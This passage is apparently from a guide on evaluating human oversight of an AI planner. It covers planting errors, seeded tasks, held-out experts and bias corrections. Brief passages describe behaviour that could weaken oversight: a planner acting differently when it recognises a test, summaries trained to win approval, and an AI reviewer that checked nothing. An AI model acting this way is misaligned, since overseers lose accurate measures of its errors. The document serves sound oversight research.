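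The odds ratio compares the odds of a miss, meaning missed errors divided by caught ones. These odds are 46 to 54 for B's errors and 22 to 78 for the reference errors, so the odds ratio is 3.0. It is useful when the evaluator knows about only a fraction of the missed errors. If each set of records lacks nine tenths of its missed errors, the odds ratio is still 3.0, while the clustering ratio rises from 2.1 to 2.9. The odds ratio also has no upper limit. However, people may misread an odds ratio of 3 as "three times as likely to be missed". The odds ratio and the clustering ratio are close when misses are rare, but if reviewers miss 90% of a planner's errors and 50% of the reference errors, the odds ratio is 9 and the clustering ratio is 1.8.

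All these measures count a misplaced index and a lost payroll as one error each. To weight errors by harm, let h(x) be the average harm from an undetected error of kind x. The expected harm per task is then E[e × m × h], and a company should use this quantity to decide whether to use a planner. Weighting by harm can reverse a ranking. Per 1,000 tasks, A makes 8 undetected errors on checkable tasks and 14 on hard ones, while B makes 4 and 42. If each undetected error costs $10,000 on a checkable task and $1,000 on a hard one, A's errors cost $94,000 and B's cost $82,000. B's errors cost less in total whenever an undetected error on a checkable task costs more than seven times as much as one on a hard task.

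Littlewood and colleagues did something similar in the paper on fault detection, weighting each fault by how often it would make the program fail. This weighting can make a large difference. According to their later review, a study of IBM systems found that a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A checker who specialised in those would find many faults but prevent almost no failures. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) uses a comparable quantity, "residual hazard", for programs that monitor machine perception. This is the danger that remains despite the monitor, and it is scored separately from how much the monitor reduces the system's availability. A company reviewing plans would likewise want to measure the burden of false alarms separately from the harm of undetected errors.

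Harm estimates are often guesses, and one rare disaster can outweigh everything else in the sum. It therefore makes sense to report the plain count as well, with the clustering ratio to show how misleading the record of caught errors can be. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide, and the same doubt applies to any single number here. A table of error rates and miss rates for each kind of case is more useful because readers can compute all five measures from it.

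### What counts as a case

Treating x as a task was convenient, but the miss rate depends on the error as much as on the task. Suppose that in migration plans the engineers miss 60% of omitted steps and 10% of wrong commands. An evaluator who plants equal numbers of each will measure a miss rate of 35% for migrations. If nine out of ten of the planner's own errors in migrations are omissions, the engineers miss 55% of its errors there, and an evaluator who sorts errors only by kind of task would not see the difference.

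Sorting by kind of error alone hides differences between tasks. Engineers may quickly notice that a migration plan omits a backup but miss that a change to the monitoring system omits an alert. A case should therefore be a kind of error within a kind of task, such as an omitted step in a migration.

An evaluator can estimate failure rates only for classes of similar tasks, because a single task gives nothing to average. Strigini and colleagues make this point about X-ray cases, each of which differs from all the others in some respect. They would put two cases in one class if the cases are alike in everything that significantly affects how hard they are for the reader and the program. An evaluator can also apply rates by class to a new mix of work. If difficult cases make up 20% of the cancers instead of 10%, as in their imagined trial, the same rates give 23.5% failures instead of 18.9%.

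Classes that are too broad hide clustering. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues split the covariance into two parts:

P(undetected error) = E[e] × E[m] + covariance between classes + average covariance within classes

This was written for two versions of a program, and the labels here are for a planner and its reviewers. An evaluator who has only class averages can calculate the clustering between classes but has to assume that there is none within them. If the company put all its tasks into one class, it would predict 22 undetected errors per 1,000 for B instead of 46, because all of B's clustering would be within that class.

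The railway experiment shows that faults in the same class can differ widely in how often reviewers miss them. Twelve of the sixteen planted faults formed one class because they did not involve train subroutes, a feature of the signalling code. All the students who read the code found one of these faults, but 78% of them missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used the results for each fault to estimate that two rounds of code reading would leave 24.4% of faults undetected. The estimate based only on the averages for the two classes was 20.7%.

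Mixing easy and hard films in one class can also make readers seem to depend on the program when they don't. The reader and the program will tend to succeed and fail on the same films, even if the reader ignores the program's marks. Strigini and colleagues saw no way to rule this out without more detailed data, and possibly larger trials.

Larger trials cost more money, and finer classes contain fewer errors each. Five kinds of task and the four kinds of plan error that Ghosh and colleagues used make 20 classes, so B's 100 errors per 1,000 tasks average five per class. A reasonable compromise is to start with the distinctions that engineers expect to affect how easily reviewers catch an error, then merge classes whose miss rates prove similar.

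### Choosing the reference errors

When each case is a kind of error, "spread evenly" has no obvious meaning. If the evaluator divides omissions into three kinds and gives every kind equal weight, omissions count three times as much as they would as a single kind. Someone has to decide which errors the reference set contains and in what proportions. This decision can move the ratio from well above 1 to below 1, even if the planner and the reviewers stay the same.

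Take planners A and B again, with the same engineers. The shares in this table are invented:

| Reference errors | Share on hard tasks | Miss rate | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over tasks | 20% | 22% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Errors in human-written plans | 40% | 34% | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Catalogue with equal halves | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| An earlier planner's errors | 70% | 52% | 0.42 | 0.88 |

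B's errors cluster strongly by the first standard and not at all by the last, yet the company has 46 undetected errors per 1,000 tasks in every row. B's ratio is always 2.1 times A's, because the reference miss rate cancels out when the two are compared. The reference set therefore matters less for ranking planners under the same reviewers than for determining whether a single planner's errors cluster.

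A catalogue of error types is the easiest reference to control. The company lists the kinds of flaw it knows about, makes examples of each, and uses the same examples for every planner, every year. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the proportions, which affect the result. In the railway experiment, the students who read the code missed 70.4% of the faults that involved subroutes and 33.3% of the others. A quarter of the faults involved subroutes, so the overall miss rate was 42.6%. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 51.9%. If the same students missed half of some planner's errors, the ratio of that miss rate to the reference miss rate would be about 1.17 with the actual proportions and 0.96 with equal ones.

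Catalogues also tend to contain errors that somebody has already found. The railway faults came from fieldwork at signalling contractors, and a company would probably start from its incident reports. These sources will underrepresent errors that nobody notices, so the catalogue's miss rate may be too low and the planner's ratio too high. Adding errors because they are known to be hard to find lowers the ratio.

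Errors in human-written plans are the right reference if the company is deciding whether to let a planner do work that engineers do now. A ratio above 1 then means that the engineers' usual success in checking each other's plans won't fully carry over to the planner's. Almeida and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between human and AI errors can be large and go in either direction. But using this reference takes a lot of work, because someone has to search old plans for missed errors as thoroughly as they search the planner's plans. The old plans must also cover similar work, or the ratio will partly reflect a difference in tasks. And human plans written without AI help are getting scarce. For this reason, Almeida and colleagues used programs from before language models were common, and they acknowledge that these programs don't represent how people write code today.

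An earlier planner's errors make sense as a reference when the company is deciding whether to install a new version, because both versions can work on the same tasks and the evaluator can examine their plans in the same way. But a ratio of 1 then means only that the new version's errors are as hard to catch as the old one's, which may be very hard. Small increases can also compound unnoticed. If each of five successive versions has a ratio of 1.2 to the one before, the last has a ratio of about 2.5 to the original. Keeping the original planner's errors as a second, fixed reference would reveal this. The current reviewers have to judge both sets of errors, since engineers who have learned the old planner's habits may now catch errors they would once have missed.

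For the company with planner B, human-written plans are probably the best reference for first deciding whether to use it, and a fixed catalogue is more practical for later checks. The company should settle the set and the proportions before anyone sees the planner's results, because the table above shows that an evaluator who chose them afterwards could reach almost any conclusion. It should also publish the two miss rates (46% and 34%) alongside the ratio (1.35), so that readers can replace the 34% with a figure from a more suitable reference.

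## Planting known errors and setting tasks with known answers

An evaluator can't tell from the review log alone how far planner B's errors cluster in the engineers' blind spots. The evaluator can find out what the engineers miss by planting errors, which means putting known flaws into plans and seeing which flaws get approved. To find out where B errs, the evaluator can give it seeded tasks, which have a known answer or contain a known trap. A simple check then shows whether B got them wrong, without an expert judging the plan.

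Suppose the evaluator plants 100 errors in plans for checkable tasks and 100 in plans for hard ones, and the engineers miss 10 of the first group and 70 of the second. B then works on 200 seeded tasks of each type and errs on 10 checkable ones (5%) and 60 hard ones (30%). Multiplying B's error rate by the engineers' miss rate for each type, then weighting by the company's usual mix of tasks, again gives 46 undetected errors per 1,000 tasks and a clustering ratio of 2.1. The evaluator needs the seeded tasks to find out that B errs mostly on hard tasks, and the planted errors to estimate how many of B's errors the engineers miss.

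### How to plant errors

The evaluator starts by listing the kinds of error to plant, including omissions. A checklist helps with omissions because a plan could leave out any item on it. The trial in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* put ten deliberate errors into each of five medical papers by breaking published guidelines on what such papers must report. The company could use its own migration checklist the same way, deleting the nightly billing job from one plan and the backup test from another.

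Whoever writes the planted errors partly decides how hard they are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 types. AI reviewers had little trouble with the first set because the errors were so basic. The final set relied more on deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. Using harder errors makes sense for comparing AI reviewers, because a test they all pass can't show which is better. But if an evaluator keeps rewriting errors until reviewers miss them, the evaluator has chosen the miss rate, so it no longer measures how well the reviewers find errors.

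The evaluator next writes the flaws, ideally starting from a plan that the company has already carried out without trouble. The evaluator changes or removes one thing, then repairs the rest of the plan to match. If step 6, the billing job, is removed but step 9 still says "once step 6 has finished", the engineers may notice the broken reference and never think about billing. An AI model can write first drafts, but people should expect to rework them. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to hard science questions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 as they were.

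A second person, who isn't one of the reviewers, then has to confirm that each flaw is real. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used AI models to write errors into research papers and to filter out unsuitable errors. The researchers checked 40 of the errors that passed the filter and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. Recchia's team found four corrupted solutions, mostly from mathematics and related fields, that still reached the right answer. In a migration plan, a flaw like that wouldn't count as an error, because the plan would still work. The evaluator can often check whether a plan works by running it on a copy of the database.

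Planted errors that are actually harmless make reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose 10 of 100 planted errors are harmless, and the reviewers catch 72 of the 90 real ones and correctly let the other 10 pass. Their true miss rate is 20%, but the evaluator will record 28% because it counts the 10 harmless ones as misses.

The evaluator then mixes the flawed plans with ordinary ones, using the same layout and sending them at the usual times of day, and records what the engineers decide and why. The reason matters because if they reject a plan for a badly chosen maintenance window and don't notice the missing billing job, the planner will fix the window and send the plan back with the billing job still missing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore counted an error as caught only if the reviewer quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it.

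If an engineer doubts a plan but signs it anyway, that shouldn't count as a catch either. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, after changing some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores, but they revised their own rating only 21% of the time after seeing an altered score, compared with 17% after a correct one.

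False alarms have to be measured separately, because a plan without a planted flaw may still contain a real one. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes they had planted in copies of their own papers. To measure false alarms, they reviewed 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 other published papers and confirmed 263 of them. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many each system raised. The system that caught the most errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and another made 704 and caught fewer errors.

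Finally, the evaluator has to withdraw every planted plan before anyone acts on it. Because a script at this company runs whatever the engineers approve, it should refuse any plan on a list of planted ones, so that safety doesn't depend on somebody remembering. The sound version of the plan still has to go through review if the work needs doing. If the planner learns from the reviewers' verdicts, the evaluator must keep planted plans out of its training data, or the planner will learn from each missed flaw that leaving out the billing job is fine.

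### How much reviewers miss

The best-known test of human peer reviewers used three papers that a journal had already accepted. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the researchers added nine major and five minor errors to the papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine major errors. The table compares this result with those of the recent studies.

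| Reviewers | Planted errors | Share caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418–522 *BMJ* reviewers per paper | 9 major errors, three medical papers | 29–33% | *Keep calm and carry on* |
| 12 experts with teaching experience | 26 altered AI scores for teaching videos | 44% | Dong and colleagues |
| An AI checker built on GPT-5 | 90 mistakes in 15 copies of five AI papers | 60% | Bianchi and colleagues |
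| 11 AI systems | 100 errors in ten psychology papers | 30–71% | Litvak |
| The best of several AI systems | Errors in 24 papers from eight fields | 72% | Nguyen and colleagues |

No two rows use the same errors, so the last column doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people. Some of the differences between rows come from the size of the errors. In the study of teaching videos, experts caught 29% of the altered scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a different mix of sizes would have changed the overall 44%.

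The results for separate kinds of error are more useful. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did best on mistakes in mathematics and formulas (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%). The best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested caught 85% of flaws in experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas. Mathematical errors were therefore the easiest kind to catch in the first study but included the hardest kind in the second. An evaluator evidently can't take a miss rate for "formula errors" from one study and reuse it elsewhere.

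Omissions are the errors AI reviewers miss most consistently. Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting all its measures, and no system flagged their absence. Fox and colleagues' AI judges of clinical notes also had trouble detecting missing facts. But Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors, and seven is a small number, so these results are better evidence that AI reviewers have a blind spot for omissions than of its size.

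Individual reviewers also differ a lot. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every planted error, and some found none. A company with two engineers should therefore test those two, since an average for engineers in general may describe neither.

### Mills's estimate of the errors that remain

Software engineers have planted errors since the 1970s, often to estimate how many real ones were left in a program. A report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who borrowed it from biologists' methods of counting animals. Suppose a tester finds s of S planted errors, along with n real ones. If real and planted errors are equally easy to find, the tester has found the same share of both, so n/N is about s/S, where N is the real total.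 Rearranging gives

N ≈ nS/s

In the report's example, a program contains 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. A tester finds 19 real errors and 6 planted ones, so the estimated number of real errors is 19 × 20 / 6, or about 63. If 5 of the 25 errors found had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105. With only 20 planted errors, finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot.

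A larger sample would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help if real errors are harder to find than planted ones, as they are when a planner's errors cluster in its reviewers' blind spots. Suppose the company plants 100 errors, 80 on checkable tasks and 20 on hard ones, and the engineers catch 78 of them. They also catch 78 of planner A's own errors per 1,000 tasks and 54 of planner B's. For A, the estimate is 78 × 100 / 78 = 100 errors, 22 of them undetected, which is correct. For B, it is 54 × 100 / 78, or about 69 errors, 15 of them undetected, but B actually made 100 errors and 46 went undetected. Someone who trusted the estimates would conclude that B is safer than A, when about twice as many of its errors go undetected.

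The 1977 report anticipated this problem, explaining that if some errors are inherently harder to find, the tester in practice samples only the easier ones and the estimate covers only those. It also works out versions of the estimate that sort errors by difficulty. For B, sorting by type of task is enough. The engineers catch 90% of planted errors on checkable tasks and 30% on hard ones, so B's 36 caught errors on checkable tasks imply 40 in total, and its 18 on hard tasks imply 60. Together they give the correct total of 100.

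Sorting works only if B's errors of each type are as easy to catch as the planted ones. Suppose most of B's errors on hard tasks are subtle omissions, so the engineers catch only 15% of them. They would then catch 9, and the estimate for hard tasks would be 30 errors instead of 60. If they never catch some type of error, s and n are both zero and the formula gives no estimate. Litvak considers a similar correction for research papers, in which each caught error would count ten times if reviewers catch a tenth of the errors of that type. Litvak rejects it for now because some errors were not caught by any system.

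The estimate can still give a rough idea. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers. If 83% of those reports were correct, as in the sample the team checked, and the checker caught 60% of real mistakes, the same share as for planted ones, the papers contain an average of about 6.5 mistakes each. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the assumption behind such estimates "troubling", but says they are better than a plain guess and recommends making several estimates in different ways.

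### How the rarity of errors affects reviewers

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which volunteers or professionals look for, say, a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a letter among similar letters. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that making targets rarer can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high. Mind wandering also seems to contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to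 mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during such a search and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Reading a plan takes minutes and searching a picture takes seconds, so the numbers may not apply to engineers. If the effect still does, an evaluator who puts a flaw into every second plan will measure reviewers who are much more alert than usual. Dong and colleagues altered more than a quarter of the scores their experts saw and warned the experts that the AI could be wrong. In everyday use, with fewer errors and no warning, the experts might have caught less than 44% of the errors.

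When flaws are rare, the planner's errors can appear to cluster in reviewers' blind spots even if they don't. Suppose the engineers miss 10% of planted errors in a test where half the plans are flawed, but 30% of the planner's errors in ordinary work, where flaws are rare. The ratio of the miss rates would be 3 even if both sets contained the same kinds of error. The evaluator should therefore measure both rates under the same conditions.

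Planting errors at a realistic rate is slow, though. To collect 200 planted errors at a rate of one in 20 plans, the engineers have to review 4,000 plans. A company that can't wait that long could try a high rate in some months and a low rate in others. If the engineers miss about the same share of planted errors at both rates, the evaluator can use the higher one.

The mix of errors matters too. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people who looked for two kinds of target missed more of the rarer kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 160 students search for a T or an O among similar letters. They added trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. When all the added targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials,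 but no better at finding the other.

Planting errors may therefore train the company's engineers to find only those errors. If they get better at spotting catalogue errors but not B's own, B's clustering ratio will rise even though B hasn't changed. The evaluator can check for this by holding back some kinds of error until late in the test, then comparing the engineers' results with those of a similar group that has seen these kinds from the start.

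Some organisations plant targets partly to train their staff. Many countries require airports to use a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners straight away when they have found one. Screeners with poor monthly results have to take more training. Becker and colleagues suggest that the system may also help screeners notice real weapons. A company could plant errors for the same reason, but it should monitor false alarms. False alarms hardly changed in Becker's experiments, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms.

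Telling reviewers the result each time may also make them more inclined to report no errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every trial, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. If the aim is to measure, it is safer to withdraw the planted plans quietly and go over the results with the engineers at the end.

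### Building seeded tasks

For the index error, an evaluator could set up a copy of the company's servers on which one index shows zero uses on the main server, although the replica's reports use it all day. B's task is to free up disk space, and a line of code checks whether B's plan deletes that index. The evaluator should write this check before B sees the task. The evaluator should also set a twin task in which the index is unused, because otherwise a planner that never deletes anything would get a perfect score.

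The evaluator also needs many versions of the task, with different tables and workloads. Fifty runs of the same task measure how often B gets that task wrong, which may be a poor guide to its error rate on indexes in general.

Past work is another source of tasks with known answers. If a change to the billing system two years ago contained a mistake that took months to surface, the company now knows what a good plan would have looked like, although nobody knew at the time. PostgresAI's test used past changes in a similar way.

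The main difficulty is that tasks with a clear answer tend to be easy to check, while B's most dangerous errors are on tasks that are hard to check. The evaluator can get round this by knowing something the reviewers don't. The index task is hard for the engineers to check because they look at the main server, but it is easy for the evaluator, who set up the replica. This works when the difficulty comes from missing evidence, but when a task calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a new schedule is fair to the night staff, the company needs a held-out expert.

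An answer key can contain mistakes. Recchia and colleagues took 319 medical exam questions with an official answer key and had two clinicians answer each one. Neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 of them, and the researchers set those aside. They also wrote 48 questions about grammar in Lojban, an invented language, and used a computer program to confirm which sentences were correct. One experienced speaker still argued that 18 of the questions had no correct answer. Mistakes in the key matter most when a planner seldom errs. If B errs on 5% of tasks and the key is wrong on another 3%, B will appear to err on about 8%.

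B's failures on seeded tasks are also a good source of realistic errors for testing the reviewers. Artificial flaws may be easier or harder to notice than a planner's real ones. Nguyen and colleagues worry that errors written by AI models may be the kind that AI reviewers find obvious, and Recchia and colleagues doubt that theirs resemble what a deceptive model would produce. An evaluator can avoid some of this uncertainty by sending the engineers plans in which B fell for a trap, a few at a time, as if they were ordinary plans. The known answers establish that these plans are wrong, so the engineers' verdicts show whether they noticed.

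Suppose the engineers approve 48 of the 60 plans in which B erred on hard seeded tasks. Their miss rate is then 80%, compared with 70% for planted errors on hard tasks. B's errors are therefore harder to catch than planted ones even within the same type of task, and about 52 errors per 1,000 tasks go undetected instead of 46. The multiplication at the start of this section would not have included the extra 6.

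### When reviewers or planners recognise the test

Reviewers who expect errors may read differently. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians judge an AI model's answers to the medical exam questions, which they had chosen so that the model got only about 20% right. They told the clinicians this only partway through. One clinician, who judged all 319 questions, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the announcement and 58% after. The other clinicians, who divided the questions among themselves, hardly changed. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so this is only suggestive, but it would be unwise to assume that a warning has no effect.

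Keeping the whole exercise secret probably won't work for long, since the engineers will find out when the first planted plan is withdrawn, and they may resent it. It is better to tell them that the company plants errors all year round, without saying when. They may then be a little more careful than before, but they will be equally careful with planted and real errors, so the measured miss rate will apply to their ordinary work.

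A planner can recognise a test too, perhaps because it saw the answers in training. Litvak published all 100 errors, accepting that this ends their usefulness as a test. A company should keep its seeded tasks private and replace them regularly. A planner may also notice an odd server name or a database with no real customers, and take more care than usual. To find out how obvious the seeded tasks are, the evaluator can mix them with real ones and ask a few engineers and another AI model to pick them out. The planner can probably recognise any that they find, and it might recognise others that they miss.

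The review log can also be used to check the seeded tasks. The engineers find errors in 36 of B's 800 plans for checkable tasks, or 4.5%. They catch 90% of planted errors on such tasks, so B's real error rate should be about 5%. If B errs on only 1% of the checkable seeded tasks, then either those tasks are too easy or B behaves differently on them. This comparison is less reliable for hard tasks. The engineers catch so few errors there that a low estimate from the log may only mean that B's errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

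## Using held-out experts to find what reviewers missed

Seeded tasks work only when somebody knows the right answer beforehand, and for much of the company's real work nobody does. The company can instead ask a held-out expert to recheck plans that the engineers approved. A held-out expert is a more thorough judge whose verdicts weren't used in training the planner or in the ordinary review. The company might hire a database consultant for a month, or use its own most senior engineer if that person doesn't normally review planner B's plans. The separation matters because training tends to remove the errors that the judges notice. If B's developers had trained it on the consultant's verdicts, the consultant would tend to miss B's remaining errors too.

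### Choosing which approved plans to recheck

Expert time is expensive, but a company that has experts recheck only the doubtful plans can greatly underestimate how many errors its reviewers miss. Suppose B handles 10,000 tasks in a year. The engineers reject 540 plans and approve 9,460, of which 460 contain an undetected error. They noted some doubt about 200 of the plans they approved, and 30 of those contain an error. An expert who rechecks only those 200 plans finds 30 errors, and the company concludes that its engineers missed 30 errors out of 570, or 5%. They actually missed 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. The other 430 errors are in plans that raised no doubts, as one would expect of errors in a blind spot.

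Rechecking rejected plans helps even less. It shows how many rejections were false alarms, but a rejected plan can't contain an undetected error. For the same reason, Bianchi and colleagues couldn't use the mistakes their AI checker reported to work out what share of all mistakes it had found, so they had to plant errors. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how large the uncertainty can be. AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 submitted papers, and human experts accept 120 of those 200. If nobody reads the other 800, the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers.

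Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors give many patients a cheap test and send some of them for an expensive, conclusive one. They are more likely to send patients whose cheap test was positive, so the conclusive test seldom reveals the sick patients that the cheap test missed. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, and Arifin and Yusof (2025) work through it in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They use data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom then had angiography, an invasive test for narrowed heart arteries.

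| | Diseased | Not diseased | No angiography | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the patients who had both the scan and angiography, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases of disease, or 97.5%. But 30% of the patients with a positive scan had angiography, compared with 3.5% of those with a negative one. The correction weights each confirmed case by the inverse of its group's chance of having angiography. Each of the 195 detected cases stands for 1,423/427, or about 3.3 patients, and each of the 5 missed cases stands for 1,265/44, or about 29. The corrected totals are about 650 detected cases and 144 missed ones. The scan therefore missed 18% of cases, about seven times the uncorrected 2.5%.

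This correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those sent for angiography were as likely to be ill as those who weren't. Doctors who choose patients by symptoms or age would break that assumption. When Arifin and Yusof take age into account, the scan's estimated catch rate rises from 82% to 84%. With a method that lets the choice depend on the disease itself, it falls to 71%. A company that picks approved plans by hunch will face the same uncertainty. Even the share of approved plans with an error, which needs no weights when the choice depends only on the verdict, becomes unreliable if other information influences the choice. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem with the equivalent medical figures. Drawing plans at random avoids this because the company then knows each plan's chance of selection.

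Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose a way to validate programs that search medical records for a disease. Clinicians check every patient the program flags and a simple random sample of the rest. Similarly, the company would check all 540 rejected plans for false alarms and, say, one approved plan in ten. If the expert rechecks 946 approved plans and finds about 46 errors, each counts as ten, which gives an estimate of 460 undetected errors and a miss rate of 460/(540 + 460), or 46%. Without this weighting, the company would calculate 46/(540 + 46), or 8%.

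The chances of selection don't have to be equal. In general,

estimated undetected errors = sum of 1/(the plan's chance of selection), over all the errors the expert finds

Suppose the expert rechecks one in five approved plans for hard tasks and one in twenty for checkable ones. The expert then sees 364 hard-task plans with about 84 errors and 382 checkable-task plans with about 2. The estimate is 84 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 460, as before. This design takes 200 fewer checks, and its estimate varies less from sample to sample because the expert spends more time where the undetected errors are. Tang and colleagues suggest starting with a small sample in which every case has the same chance of selection, then putting more of the remaining checks into groups where missed cases seem common. In their simulations, this helped when the missed cases were concentrated in certain groups and made little difference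 otherwise. Every approved plan, even a routine one, must still have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group of plans that the expert never sees.

### How the expert should work

A random sample contains the right plans, but it won't help if the expert reads them the same way the engineers did. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested what happens when people check an AI's answer they have already seen. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The freelancers first said how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw the answer of GPT-4, an old model that got 75% of the questions right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

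After doing this research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The research did help a little, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But their final answers were right 73–74% of the time, no better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and that half did no better than the rest. Some participants said they had concluded that GPT-4 was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

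Recchia and colleagues point out that these were lay people, and that the bias may be weaker among experts. A database consultant knows where to look for a contradiction, but may still stop looking once the first few steps check out if they already know that two engineers approved the plan. The company should therefore give the expert the task, the plan's steps and access to the servers, but withhold the engineers' verdict and B's summary of why the plan is safe. If training rewarded B for getting approval, the summary may be better at persuading people than at informing them.

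Where possible, the expert should also write down an answer before seeing B's. For the index task, the expert would list the indexes that nobody needs. Writing a whole rival plan for a migration would take too long, but the expert could list what any sound plan must contain. The missing billing job would then be an item on the list with no matching step in B's plan. The expert's answer may differ from B's without either being wrong, so the last step is to work out whether B's plan would fail.

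The expert also needs more time than the engineers had, and better tools, such as access to the replica's statistics.

An AI model can also serve as the expert, but the company shouldn't let it decide how much to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, the researchers told an AI reviewer how often the drafts it was checking contained errors. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either nothing or nine lines of the company's accounts, switching between the two at an error rate somewhere from 2% to 5%. About 4.9% of B's approved plans contain an error, so a model that knew this might check everything or nothing. The company can avoid this by making the lookups compulsory.

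Good results can also be misleading. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that people could catch the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and people did best when they didn't consult it at all. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

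That strategy can beat both partners without any real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70%, while a model scores 75%. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the others, together they score 85% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75), but the person catches none of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. This doesn't explain all of Bowman's results, because Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for questions about long stories that people had no time to read.

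Like the reviewers, a held-out expert can catch B's errors on familiar tasks but accept its plans for unfamiliar ones. The expert should record whether they could have done each task unaided, so the company can calculate separate catch rates for the tasks they could and couldn't have done. As B takes on harder work, more of its plans will be for unfamiliar tasks.

The company also has to test its experts with planted errors, preferably ones that the engineers missed, since these are closest to what the experts are looking for. False alarms matter a great deal at this stage because undetected errors are rare. The experts whom Dong and colleagues tested caught 44% of the altered scores and wrongly disputed 10% of the sound ones. An expert with those rates would report errors in 11.65% of B's approved plans, and about four in five of these reports would be false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published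 a correction for imperfect tests in 1978, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, apply to an AI judge:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For B this gives (11.65% − 10%) / (44% − 10%), or about 4.9%, which is correct. But if the company had measured the expert's false alarm rate as 12% instead of 10%, the formula would have given a negative number. It is safer to reduce the false alarms first by asking the expert to demonstrate each error, for example by running the faulty step on a copy of the database.

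### When experts disagree

Kim and colleagues also measured how often experts agree when they judge reviewers' criticisms. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, 908 in total. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. When both thought it was correct, they agreed on its significance, rated on three levels, 59.9% of the time.

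The first figure is less reassuring than it looks because most of the criticisms were correct, so two scientists who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that discounts chance agreement, is only 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82, since kappa can be low simply because one verdict is much more common than the other. The two values differ because chance agreement is calculated differently for each measure, and works out at about 80% for kappa and 20% for AC1.

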